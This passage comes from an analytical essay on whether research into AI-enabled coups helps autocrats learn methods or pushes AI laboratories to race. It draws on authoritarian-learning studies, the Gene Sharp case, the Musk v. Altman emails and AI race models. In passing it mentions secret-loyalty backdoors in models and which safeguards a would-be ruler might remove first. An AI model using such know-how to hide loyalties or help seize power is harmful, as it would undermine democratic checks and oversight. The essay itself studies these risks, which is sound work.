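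### Synthesis and respectability

Bostrom's warning about repeating public facts matters most when few people have put those facts together. Suppose a plan depends on five public facts. A reader working alone has a 60 per cent chance of knowing each one, and a leader with expert staff has a 95 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the lone reader has about an 8 per cent chance of knowing all five, and the leader has about a 77 per cent chance. An article that collects all five would raise the lone reader's chance by about 92 percentage points and the leader's by about 23.

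These invented figures support Hadshar's view that the less informed ruler has more to learn. They also show how a good AI system could put a lone reader in much the same position as a leader with a staff. The reader would still have to carry out the plan, and Oufkir's annotations did not help him do that. Technical research can carry a similar risk. Building test models with secret loyalties helps auditors learn to detect such loyalties, but it could also help someone hide one.

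Serious discussion could also make seizing power seem respectable. An aide who would never propose a coup might feel able to mention a scenario from a well-regarded institute. Davidson notes that leaders who are dismantling democratic checks need plausible justifications, because they depend on supporters who have some ethical standards. Such a leader could cite a warning that somebody is bound to seize power with AI, and claim to be the least bad candidate.

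Luttwak's handbook gives some reason to doubt that this effect is large. Harvard University Press publishes it, yet it has not made military coups acceptable in mature democracies, where they remain very rare. This example is less reassuring about gradual entrenchment. Davidson considers democracies much less secure against it, and cites Hungary and Venezuela, where leaders removed checks on their power one by one. Each of those steps needed a public argument in its favour, so a scholarly phrase or a reputable source would be more useful to a leader taking them than to a general staging a coup.

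## Do autocrats learn from published analysis?

Rulers who want to stay in power study how other rulers kept or lost it. Political scientists call this authoritarian learning. In a 2017 review, Stephen Hall and Thomas Ambrosio defined it as authoritarian regimes choosing survival methods based on what has worked or failed for other governments. In the introduction to *The Authoritarian International* (2023), Hall widened the definition to include lessons from a regime's own past.

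If autocrats learn from scholarship, an analysis of how AI could keep a ruler in power might help the people it warns about. The evidence is indirect, because most studies examine whether regimes learn from one another, not whether they read political science.

### Where regimes get their lessons

A regime can learn from its own experience, the fate of other regimes, allies' advice and published research. Belarus offers good examples of the first three, but not of learning from research.

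In 2006 the Belarusian authorities let protesters set up a tent city in central Minsk. About 10,000 people gathered there, and clearing them by force brought more Western sanctions. When protests broke out again in 2010, the security forces kept people from gathering in the centre and quickly made arrests. Hall, whose book relies heavily on anonymous interviews, calls this a direct lesson from the earlier failure.

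President Alyaksandr Lukashenka also watched an uprising remove his friend Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's president, in 2000. The two had visited each other regularly, and protesters in Belgrade shouted that Lukashenka would be next. Mostly nonviolent uprisings known as colour revolutions then brought down more governments, in Georgia (2003), Ukraine (2004) and Kyrgyzstan (2005). In 2005, the Belarusian security service compiled a dossier on these events, using information from embassy staff in Kyiv.

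Allies give advice in meetings and training exercises. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, has an anti-terrorist centre where, according to Hall, members practise tactics for dealing with protesters. *Developing best practices "against terrorists who protest"* describes five regional organisations in the Middle East and the former Soviet Union as "learning clubs" for autocracies. Governments also talk privately. In 2012 Nikolai Patrushev, then head of Russia's Security Council, flew to Algiers to discuss the Arab uprisings with an Algerian counterpart, as Hall recounts in an article about the book.

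Research is the hardest source to trace because an official may read a book without leaving any sign of it, and the book probably describes events the official watched anyway. One of Hall's interviewees joked that you can find 90 per cent of what to do on Google. Hall sees some truth in this but thinks direct dialogue between officials is a much stronger influence. Even if officials did learn that much from Google, they would mostly find news, speeches and laws there, not political science.

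### What regimes learned from uprisings

During the Arab uprisings that began in December 2010, some rulers had weeks or months to watch others fall, which gave researchers a sequence to study. *Authoritarian Learning and Authoritarian Resilience* (Heydemann and Leenders, 2011) argues that citizens and regimes were both learning during this period. Citizens copied slogans and methods from protesters in other countries, which at first gave them the advantage. Regimes where protests started later then adapted to those methods and judged how other governments were likely to react. Several decided that their best chance was to use repression and wait.

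Koesel and Bunce (2013), in *Diffusion-Proofing*, asked whether rulers act before an uprising reaches them, comparing how Russia and China responded to the colour revolutions and the Arab uprisings. Both leaderships took similar preventive measures against both waves, although the waves did not seem equally threatening to them. One might have expected leaders to react most strongly to revolts in neighbouring countries with similar governments. Koesel (2018), in *Guardians of the Status Quo*, extended the comparison to Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia.

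This suggests that autocrats will act on a fairly remote danger, which is some reason to worry about published warnings. But in both waves they were reacting to governments that had actually fallen, and a scholar's forecast is much easier to ignore.

Rulers also seem to prefer examples from regimes like their own. Bank and Edel's *How Authoritarian Regimes Learn* compared Algeria, Bahrain, Jordan and Syria in the early phase of the uprisings. The four regimes responded very differently and learned mainly from regimes close to them. *Do they know something we don't?*, a study of how repression spreads, found that autocracies follow others with similar institutions but, to the author's surprise, not those that had faced similar dissent. A ruler would probably find such examples much more relevant than a general theory from a foreign university.

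Some of this apparent learning may just be regimes responding in the same way to the same problem. Lynch (2016), in *How Arab Authoritarian Regimes Learned to Defeat Popular Protests*, points out that nobody needed to teach these governments to jail dissidents or censor the press. Similarly, when Tunisia's Ennahda party gave up power in 2013, soon after a coup in Egypt, many observers assumed the coup had frightened it. The scholar Monica Marks traced the decision mostly to local politics and disagreements inside the party.

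Lynch does think that regimes learned less obvious techniques. Governments that had spied on dissidents for decades still had to work out how to infiltrate social media. AI is probably more like social media than like prisons in this respect, so it is only partly reassuring that autocrats already know how to repress people.

Matching texts are better evidence of learning than matching behaviour. Hall cites research that found identical wording in laws on public assembly, civil society and political participation in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The wording probably spread through a regional assembly that harmonises its members' legislation.

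### Why a lesson may not help

Autocrats cannot always reproduce a system that they know has worked elsewhere. In a party state, such as China, a ruling party supervises every institution of government through a parallel one of its own. Scholars have described this system in great detail, and the political scientist Julian Waller considers it an exceptionally stable way to organise an autocracy. Yet in a 2026 interview, Statecraft's *How to Build an Authoritarian Regime*, he notes that nobody has built a successful party state since the Cold War.

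Regimes can also learn the wrong lesson. Viktor Yanukovych lost his bid for Ukraine's presidency in the Orange Revolution of 2004 and won the office in 2010. He believed that Leonid Kuchma, the president during the revolution, had erred by letting too many factions compete and failing to control state institutions. Yanukovych therefore took control of those institutions and cut rival factions off from money and jobs. When mass protests began in 2013, the people he had shut out helped remove him.

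General research may be especially easy to misapply. The political scientist Daniel Treisman studied every democratisation between 1800 and 2015 and listed the mistakes that commonly led dictators to lose power. According to The Moscow Times (2019), they include starting limited reforms that get out of hand, overestimating popular support, and using too much repression. An autocrat who read this list as advice would get little help from it, because a ruler facing a crowd has to decide whether reform or repression is the bigger risk that week, and the list includes both.

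Allied autocracies may also share less with each other than their common interests suggest. *Comrades in Tweets?* (Gabuev and Kovachich, 2021) found that Chinese and Russian online propagandists had similar goals and tactics but mostly worked separately. Cooperation among autocracies may have grown since then. A report described in To Vima's *Russia, China pillars of authoritarianism* attributes two-thirds of the incidents of authoritarian cooperation it recorded in 2024–2026 to China, Russia and Iran. These included joint consultations on governance and the spread of technologies that make repression easier.

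Hadshar suggests that the ruler of a country with little AI might learn from an outside analyst. But such a ruler has to get the technology from a supplier, who can send people to explain what it does. For most purposes, their explanations would be more useful than a think tank's report.

### Iran, Russia and Gene Sharp

The best-documented case of autocrats reading a scholar involves the American political scientist Gene Sharp. His short book *From Dictatorship to Democracy* explains how to bring down a dictatorship without violence. It first appeared in Thailand in 1993, for Burmese dissidents, and the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict now offers it as a free download in 32 languages, including Russian. The book lists 198 nonviolent methods, including wearing symbolic colours, skywriting and mass strikes, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Iran a new audience for US protest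 guidebook*.

Iranian officials knew of this work. Waging Nonviolence's *Public service announcement in Iran warns of U.S.-backed nonviolent coup* (2009) describes a cartoon, broadcast by the Intelligence Ministry in 2008, in which Sharp, the financier George Soros and the American senator John McCain plotted against Iran in the White House. After huge protests over the disputed election of June 2009, the government put more than a hundred people on trial together. The prosecutor told the court that the protesters had already carried out more than 100 of the 198 steps in Sharp's manual. The translation in Iran Human Rights Documentation Center's *The Complete Text of the First Indictment* shows that he also quoted a book by Robert Helvey, whom he called Sharp's student. He claimed that an unnamed "spy" in detention had explained another of the manual's techniques, protesting in ways a government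 finds hard to forbid, such as religious observances.

The number is very weak evidence of the foreign direction the prosecutor alleged. Any large movement will use many methods from a list long enough to include marches, strikes and coloured clothing, whether or not its members have heard of Sharp.

It is harder to say whether he believed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Do Iran's hard-liners really believe 'velvet revolution' plot?* concluded that a core group of hard-liners sincerely feared a Western conspiracy, even though Sharp's institute had an annual budget of only $150,000. The cartoon partly supports this view, since the ministry made it before the election and so did not invent its interest in Sharp for the trial. But the government was putting down the protests by force, and it did not need a book to learn how to do that.

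The government therefore seems to have used Sharp's work mainly to justify repression, and the work may also have influenced whom it treated as an enemy. The court convicted the scholar Kian Tajbakhsh of plotting a "velvet revolution", among other charges. The New York Review of Books reported that one of these was endangering state security by belonging to a public email list on Middle Eastern affairs run by a Columbia University professor. But the prosecutor would have had plenty of other material without Sharp, since the indictment also blamed the Ford Foundation, a Harvard project on bloggers, and an American scholarship that the president of Georgia had supposedly held.

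Security officers raided a Moscow printer while it was producing Sharp's book. Two independent bookshops that later sold it caught fire, according to the profile *Gene Sharp* (2013), which does not say how the fires started. The raid suggests that somebody in the security service considered the book dangerous, but it does not show that the service learned anything from it.

Russian officials studied colour revolutions closely, but their interest followed events. The Kremlin merged various loyal groups into an "anti-Maidan" movement after protests in Kyiv brought down Yanukovych in the winter of 2013–14. In May 2014, the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, told a conference in Moscow that colour revolutions were increasingly taking the form of warfare, The Moscow Times (2014) reported. The government named them a threat in its National Security Strategy the following year, according to the NATO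 Defense College. Sharp's book had been available for two decades by then, so if the book itself had alarmed them, they would probably have reacted much sooner.

Some of the Russian research may have been meant to supply excuses. The General Staff's academy had been working on ways to counter colour revolutions since late 2014. A columnist in The Moscow Times (2015) suspected that officers wanted outside "researchers" to argue for using the army against Russian citizens so that they would not have to do so themselves. This is one critic's guess, but people in power often want an expert to approve of something they have already decided to do.

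### The activists who read the same book

Sharp wrote for people living under dictatorships, and many of them found the book useful. For nearly 20 years it circulated secretly in as many as 40 countries. Srdja Popovic, a leader of Otpor, the movement that helped topple Milošević, said he had not realized how useful it would be. During Iran's protests in 2009, people discussed it on Twitter and in chat rooms.

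Claims of harm and claims of benefit deserve the same standard of proof. Popovic's statement is direct testimony from someone who used Sharp's book, and no one has similar testimony from a security official who changed tactics after reading Sharp. But it does not prove that Milošević would have stayed in power without the book. Heydemann and Leenders were sceptical of outside help more generally, and in a March 2011 policy paper, *Resilient Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, they saw little evidence that Western programmes to promote democracy had contributed to the fall of the Tunisian and Egyptian leaders.

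Even so, the book probably did more good than harm. The Iranian and Russian governments had intelligence services, allies and their own experience to learn from. Dissidents living under censorship had far fewer sources, so they learned more from a short, practical guide. Wide publication also helps a protest movement more than a ruler, because a movement needs many people to understand the plan and a ruler needs only a few informed advisers.

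Unlike Sharp's work, which described what the weak can do against the strong, threat models of AI-enabled coups describe what the strong might do, so an autocrat may find a method in them as well as an excuse. They can also show a ruler which safeguards matter most, and therefore which to remove first. The most sympathetic readers of this research are legislators, officials and company staff in democracies. Most of them, unlike Burmese dissidents, can read whatever they like, so they may gain little from one more publication unless they act on it.

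### China and the Soviet collapse

The Chinese Communist Party has spent decades studying why the Soviet Union collapsed. Unlike Iran's prosecutors, it wanted an accurate explanation, because a mistake could have ended its rule. Hall links the lessons it drew to China's mix of a state-controlled market economy, political reform and nationalism. The party also opened limited channels for public participation and tried to rein in corrupt local officials, while continuing to suppress organised dissent.

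This is the strongest case for thinking that analysis can change what a regime does. The collapse gave the leadership a motive to act, but they still had to work out why it happened. Resisting reform makes sense if Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms destroyed the Soviet party, but reforming sooner makes sense if decades of stagnation did. Research could help the leadership choose between these explanations, though a leader who had already chosen could also use it to defeat rivals.

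Still, the party did much of this work itself. A government that cares enough about a question can pay its own experts to study it for years, and they can tell its leaders things that nobody would publish. Foreign scholarship may have helped, but the party would have studied the collapse without it. Likewise, a powerful state that became seriously interested in using AI to entrench its rulers would study how to do so even without published research, though that research might help.

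China also monitors foreign research in a more routine way. It founded a national institute for scientific and technical information in 1956, and has collected and translated foreign work on a large scale ever since, to improve its laboratories and factories rather than to justify a policy. Anyone who publishes technical work on AI, including methods for hiding or detecting secret loyalties, can therefore expect Chinese specialists to be able to read it. An engineer can try a published technique right away, whereas political analysis, such as an essay about entrenchment, is of little use until it reaches someone who can influence a leader.

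### Autocrats copy laws

The clearest examples of published texts changing what autocracies do are laws, some of them from democracies. One of Hall's interviewees said that Russia took its electoral system from Germany and then kept altering it to make sure the ruling party won. Russia's 2012 "foreign agents" law was based on the American Foreign Agents Registration Act but was more restrictive. It requires organisations that receive foreign support to register under a label that Stalin's government had used for accused traitors. Restrictive laws on non-governmental organisations followed in Azerbaijan, Tajikistan, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and China between 2013 and 2017. Hall thinks the Russian example probably spread.

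Autocrats can use a foreign law more easily than a theory. Officials can translate the law, delete the parts that protect citizens and pass the rest. If critics object, officials can point out that a respected democracy has something similar. Heydemann and Leenders describe a related practice in Syria and Iran, where the regimes adopted the language and techniques of Western democracy programmes and encouraged civic organisations that looked independent but reinforced the regimes' control.

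A model law that lets a government inspect AI companies or block the release of an AI system could be more useful to an autocrat than any threat model, particularly if someone removes its clause about independent courts. Researchers may therefore be worrying about the wrong documents when they treat threat models as the dangerous part of their work and proposed safeguards as the safe part. The harm would be modest in a state that already controls its companies, but greater in a weak democracy, where a leader still needs respectable reasons for each step to gain power.

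Recommendations can also expose people. In the same policy paper, Heydemann and Leenders advised Western governments that judicial personnel in Syria and reformists within the Iranian state could be valuable agents of change. This was reasonable advice for its intended audience of diplomats, but a security service could use it to decide whom to watch. Iran had already put reformist politicians on trial, so it probably learned nothing new. A report that identified the officials most likely to resist an AI-enabled coup in a particular country would carry the same risk.

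### Would anyone learn from research on AI-enabled coups?

Most studies of authoritarian learning predate research on AI-enabled coups, so they cannot show whether any government or party has used that research. Public silence would be only weak evidence that none has, since regimes hide what they learn, partly because many want to look democratic. Hall heard that a good deal of discussion takes place in state sanatoria, and cites a report that Patrushev held meetings at ice hockey matches while he was head of Russia's security service.

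A lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that no regime has used this research. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance that some regime has used it, and a 5 per cent chance that such use would have become public by now. If nothing has come to light, the chance that a regime has used it falls only to about 19 per cent.

Much of what researchers publish would be familiar to an experienced autocracy. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, for instance, describes how AI could help authoritarians in a series of steps, from dividing and distracting the public to surveillance and automated violence. Although this looks rather like a plan, the essay would teach Beijing very little, because China already uses AI to monitor critics on social media and its government has paid for police robots.

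Regimes facing protests could learn from their own past, from fallen neighbours or from an ally's security service. Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so a ruler cannot learn from these sources how one succeeds or fails. Published analysis could therefore matter more here than Sharp's work did in Tehran or Moscow.

The lack of a precedent also makes the research less persuasive. Autocrats copy what they have seen work, and most would hesitate to risk their lives on an untested scenario by foreign academics. If somebody succeeded, that caution would disappear, and other rulers would study the real event, as Belarus studied the Orange Revolution. They would then have little need for the research. Defenders could study the event too, but too late to prevent it in at least one country.

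## Do warnings of AI dictatorship make rivals race?

A warning that the winner of the race to build advanced AI could rule everyone else also gives people a reason to try to win. In May 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified as a paid expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He told the court that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, "would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Russell called the winner-take-all struggle itself a threat to humanity, but an investor or a defence minister who accepted all of this could still decide to try to build AGI first.

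Even a warning with no detail in it could make rivals race, because they only have to learn how much is at stake, whereas an autocrat who wants to copy a method has to find one that works.

### Fear and ambition

People may race because they want to dominate others or because they fear that others will dominate them. Both motives lead them to build data centres and hire engineers, but those who race out of fear would gladly stop if everyone else did, while those who want to dominate would use a rival's restraint to get ahead.

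In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how fear alone can drive an arms race between states that don't want a fight. In his spiral model, a state that wants only security buys weapons. Its neighbour can see the weapons but not the intention, and the weapons would work just as well in an attack, so the neighbour arms too. The first state knows it meant no harm and cannot imagine that it frightened anyone, so it takes the neighbour's reaction as proof of hostility and buys more weapons, which leaves both states less safe.

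Jervis contrasted this with a deterrence model, in which one side really is aggressive and reads every concession as weakness. Advice that suits one model backfires in the other, because reassurance encourages an aggressor and threats provoke a frightened neighbour. Governments usually have to choose a policy without knowing which kind of rival they face.

AI makes the choice harder because the same system can be used for defence or conquest. A supposed monopolist sees a laboratory founded to stop it as one more competitor.

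### What OpenAI's founders were afraid of

The clearest example in AI is an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman sent to their fellow OpenAI founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman on 20 September 2017, while the four were negotiating over a for-profit company. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create one.

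But the email was mainly a warning about Musk. It said that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that it made no sense to fear a dictator at DeepMind while building a company that could produce one itself. Nine minutes later Musk replied that discussions were over. OpenAI (2024) published the full exchange while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had a motive to choose these emails over others. The wording is not in doubt, though, because the email also became an exhibit at the trial.

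*All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, by Field for The Verge, lists exhibits that show what happened before and after. In November 2015 Musk suggested calling the new laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In August 2017 Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, reported that Brockman and Sutskever insisted that no single person should ever have absolute control of AGI. In September an adviser sent Musk a table of shareholdings, described as Sutskever and Brockman's own proposal, that gave him 51.2 per cent, which complicates OpenAI's account that he simply demanded a majority.

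Testimony in 2026 made the fear sound more personal. Altman told the jury that when the founders asked what would happen to control of the company after Musk's death, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Brockman called Musk "fixated" on Hassabis and remembered Musk asking at a dinner whether Hassabis was evil, according to a Verge account reposted by AIChief. This testimony deserves less weight than the emails because both men were recalling old conversations and Musk was suing them. The jury did not settle who was right about the founders' motives, since it rejected Musk's claims for being filed too late and did not rule on their merits, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

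Fear of domination was one of several reasons for founding OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes Altman's first email to Musk on the subject, from May 2015. Altman thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He did not mention dictatorship. A month later he said the safest future was one in which AI empowered individuals, and in 2016 Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI to keep AI's power from belonging to any one company or person. Musk also testified to a different fear, that Google's Larry Page did not mind if AI wiped out humanity.

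Money and computing power explain more of what came next. By mid-2017 the founders believed that AGI would take billions of dollars of hardware, which a charity could hardly raise. Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "another reason to change course", but the founders had discussed giving up the non-profit structure eight days earlier. In the September email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their decisions and had kept them from objecting to Musk's control sooner.

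Even so, fear of DeepMind did make OpenAI compete harder. In February 2016 Brockman asked whether to hold firm on salaries. Musk answered that they should go higher, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The two laboratories had already been through a small spiral over pay. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff huge counter-offers to kill the new laboratory, and OpenAI raised everyone's pay by $100,000. OpenAI saw this as self-defence, and DeepMind may have seen its counter-offers the same way, since a new rival was hiring from the small pool of people it needed.

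The same fear also led Sutskever and Brockman to turn down a structure that would have given one person control. A warning about dictatorship thus helped to start a competitor and then to put a check on it. However, no published research on AI-enabled coups prompted either decision, because the field did not yet exist. The emails show how people act once they believe in the danger, and people can evidently come to believe in it without such research.

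### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

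The race also depends on the number of teams, *n*, the maximum capability, *μ*, and enmity, *e*. Capability varies between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. Enmity measures how much a team would mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. When *e* is 0, it does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

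Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, and one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. In return it accepts an extra chance *ε* of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*. The gain equals the loss when:

s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, no team can do better by changing its own level of safety while the others keep theirs, even though all would be safer if they all slowed down.

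The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, worked out from the formulas in the paper.

| Enmity and weight of skill | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A warning that the winner could become a dictator increases *e*. In the model, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from zero to one in two if skill counts for little and the teams know nothing. Brockman seems to have understood this and to have wanted, in the model's terms, to keep *e* well below 1. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, and that it was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

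Warnings about accidents have the opposite effect. If a team comes to think that the gap between success and disaster is twice as large as it had assumed, while its dislike of losing stays the same, *e* falls by half. An article that describes both dangers could therefore leave a team about as careful as before, while one that describes only the danger of dictatorship would make it less careful.

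More surprisingly, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' are the safest in every row of the table. A team that knows its own capability will take risks if it is weak, and the title of a 2026 study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, describes the same pattern. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. In the first row, however, where enmity is low and skill counts for little, teams that know each other's progress are safer than teams that know only their own.

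Real laboratories are somewhere in between, because they keep their newest systems to themselves for a while. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later race model, assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay.

This is awkward for research on AI-enabled coups, because 80,000 Hours and others want companies to disclose what their systems can do, and in the model such disclosure could make a close race more reckless. But secrecy makes agreements hard to reach, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Proof that a rival has no hidden programme might also reduce enmity, which is fixed in the model.

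Adding a team usually raises the risk. With *e* at 1, *μ* at 2 and no information, a third team raises it from 0 to 33 per cent, and with full information from 42 to 53 per cent. Founders who start a laboratory to prevent a monopoly are adding a team. They may also make it harder for anyone to rule alone, but the model doesn't include that benefit. It also leaves out the possibility that a winner succeeds safely and then becomes a tyrant, except in how much the losers dread losing.

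### Warnings that rivals do not believe

A race can also stop a sound warning from working. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning from its rival has to judge whether the rival is exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

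Both laboratories are afraid of losing their place, so they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even compelling evidence fails to produce joint action. If a laboratory then shares only its most alarming evidence to get a response, it can destroy trust in everything it shares. The best protection against this is a rival that is nearly able to check the evidence for itself.

Such suspicion is common. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and restricted access while defenders repaired them. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a theoretical model in which a warning makes a rival speed up even though it is certain to be true. The warning proves that the technology is dangerous,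 which gives the rival a reason to slow down, but it also suggests that the sender is ahead, which gives the rival a reason to hurry. In the model, the most advanced laboratories lose the most when rivals chase them, so they stay silent more often.

Ding finds that if the only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt the sender too, a sensible laboratory will warn only when doing so makes the accident less likely overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning leads defenders to reduce the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points, but has a 30% chance of making a rival speed up, which would increase it by 10 points. The accident becomes 1 point less likely overall (4 − 0.3 × 10 = 1). Outside rewards, such as subsidies, can lead a laboratory to warn even when doing so makes an accident more likely.

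The guarantee does not cover warnings of dictatorship, because a dictatorship would not hurt the dictator, whereas an accident would hurt every laboratory. Proof that AI could cause a catastrophe makes winning the race less attractive, but proof that it could make someone all-powerful may make winning more attractive. Warnings of dictatorship are also hard to check. A competitor can test a claim about flawed software with its own tools, but it cannot test what another company's chief executive intends to do in five years. This suggests that a warning is more likely to be believed if it concerns something an outside auditor could demonstrate, such as a secret loyalty in a particular system.

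A real disaster might not change much either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the kind of limited AI accident that is commonly hoped to act as a "Chernobyl moment". In the model, the accident makes everyone more worried but leaves them with the same reason to move first, unless it frightens governments into changing the rewards, for instance by making companies liable for harm.

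### Should democracies try to win?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even where no race exists, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes it harder to work with supposed opponents. A real race, they argued, would add the risk of conflict. They wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead.

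In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own assumptions: that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost everything) would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Under these assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. If the project survived, its builders could lose control of a hastily built system able to defeat a superpower's army. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have unprecedented power over their own country, so a democracy that raced to protect itself from dictatorship might become one anyway.

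They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that each side scores mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the other side is at least 67 per cent likely to do the same.

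A warning that makes defeat look worse, lowering its payoff from 0 to −4, raises the required confidence to about 86 per cent, which inspections might still provide. But if a warning makes sole victory look more attractive, raising its payoff from 3 to 5, racing is better at any level of confidence, and inspections alone cannot help.

This suggests that research on AI-enabled coups could slow a race by persuading a country that winning would endanger its own constitution, which would make racing alone less attractive. But Katzke and Futerman treat each state as one person. The people who run the winning project might be the ones who end up with the power, so they could be tempted by the same outcome that frightens citizens. Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which seems doubtful now that the companies developing the most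 capable systems also sell AI to the public.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks democracies should lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of them use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, puts more weight on the danger at home. According to Semafor, it argues that democracies must outpace autocracies, partly by restricting chip exports to China, while taking care to avoid catastrophe. Its central demand, as The Decoder summarises it, is that democracies not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Amodei's main worry about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, much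 as the ICML model would predict.

Amodei's case is strongest if autocracies will pursue powerful AI at full speed whatever democracies do, because restraint would then give them the lead. It is weaker if autocracies try harder when they feel threatened. A Chinese official has little reason to read "eternal 1991" as defensive, and the safeguards Amodei wants would protect people in democracies, not that official's government. Promises about what the winner would not do to other countries might reassure Beijing more, but only if Beijing could enforce them.

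### How much of the race comes from such warnings?

Nobody has measured how much of the race such warnings cause, but for today's companies the share is probably small. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a fierce race without any fear of dictatorship. Each company wants commercial leadership and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In an illustrative calculation, three racing companies pass through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. If only one company holds back, the race does not slow, because the others still gain just as much from hurrying.

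News of a rival's progress can have a similar effect. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI governance group Future of Life Institute, told Axios that power drives the industry and that nobody should believe it is love of humanity (*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, 2026). If he is right, warnings did not create the motive, though they may have given the industry a respectable way to describe it.

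Warnings probably mattered more at the start, when a handful of people were deciding whether to found a company. They could matter again with governments, which do not compete for customers and must justify their spending by a national purpose. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman wrote a month later that the idea was gaining influence but had not yet significantly changed policy. A single national project would also affect the risk of a coup, which a later section considers.

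The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. Fear of a Nazi bomb then motivated many of the scientists who built the American one. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near success, but the American work continued, and Joseph Rotblat was almost the only scientist to leave.

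Warnings have sometimes led to restraint. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments in combining DNA from different species, and laboratories largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. But the biologists were warning about accidents, and no one expected that doing the experiments first would let them rule the world.

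Nuclear arms control is a closer match. A country with a good missile shield might strike first and survive the retaliation, so each superpower feared the other's shield. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences. In a joint statement in 1990 they set out to remove the "incentives for a first nuclear strike", as Katzke and Futerman recount. Cost and doubts about whether the shields would work also made limits easier to accept. Above all, each side could count the other's launch sites from space, whereas it is much harder to see from outside what AI is being trained in a data centre.

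## Could warnings lead incumbents to entrench first?

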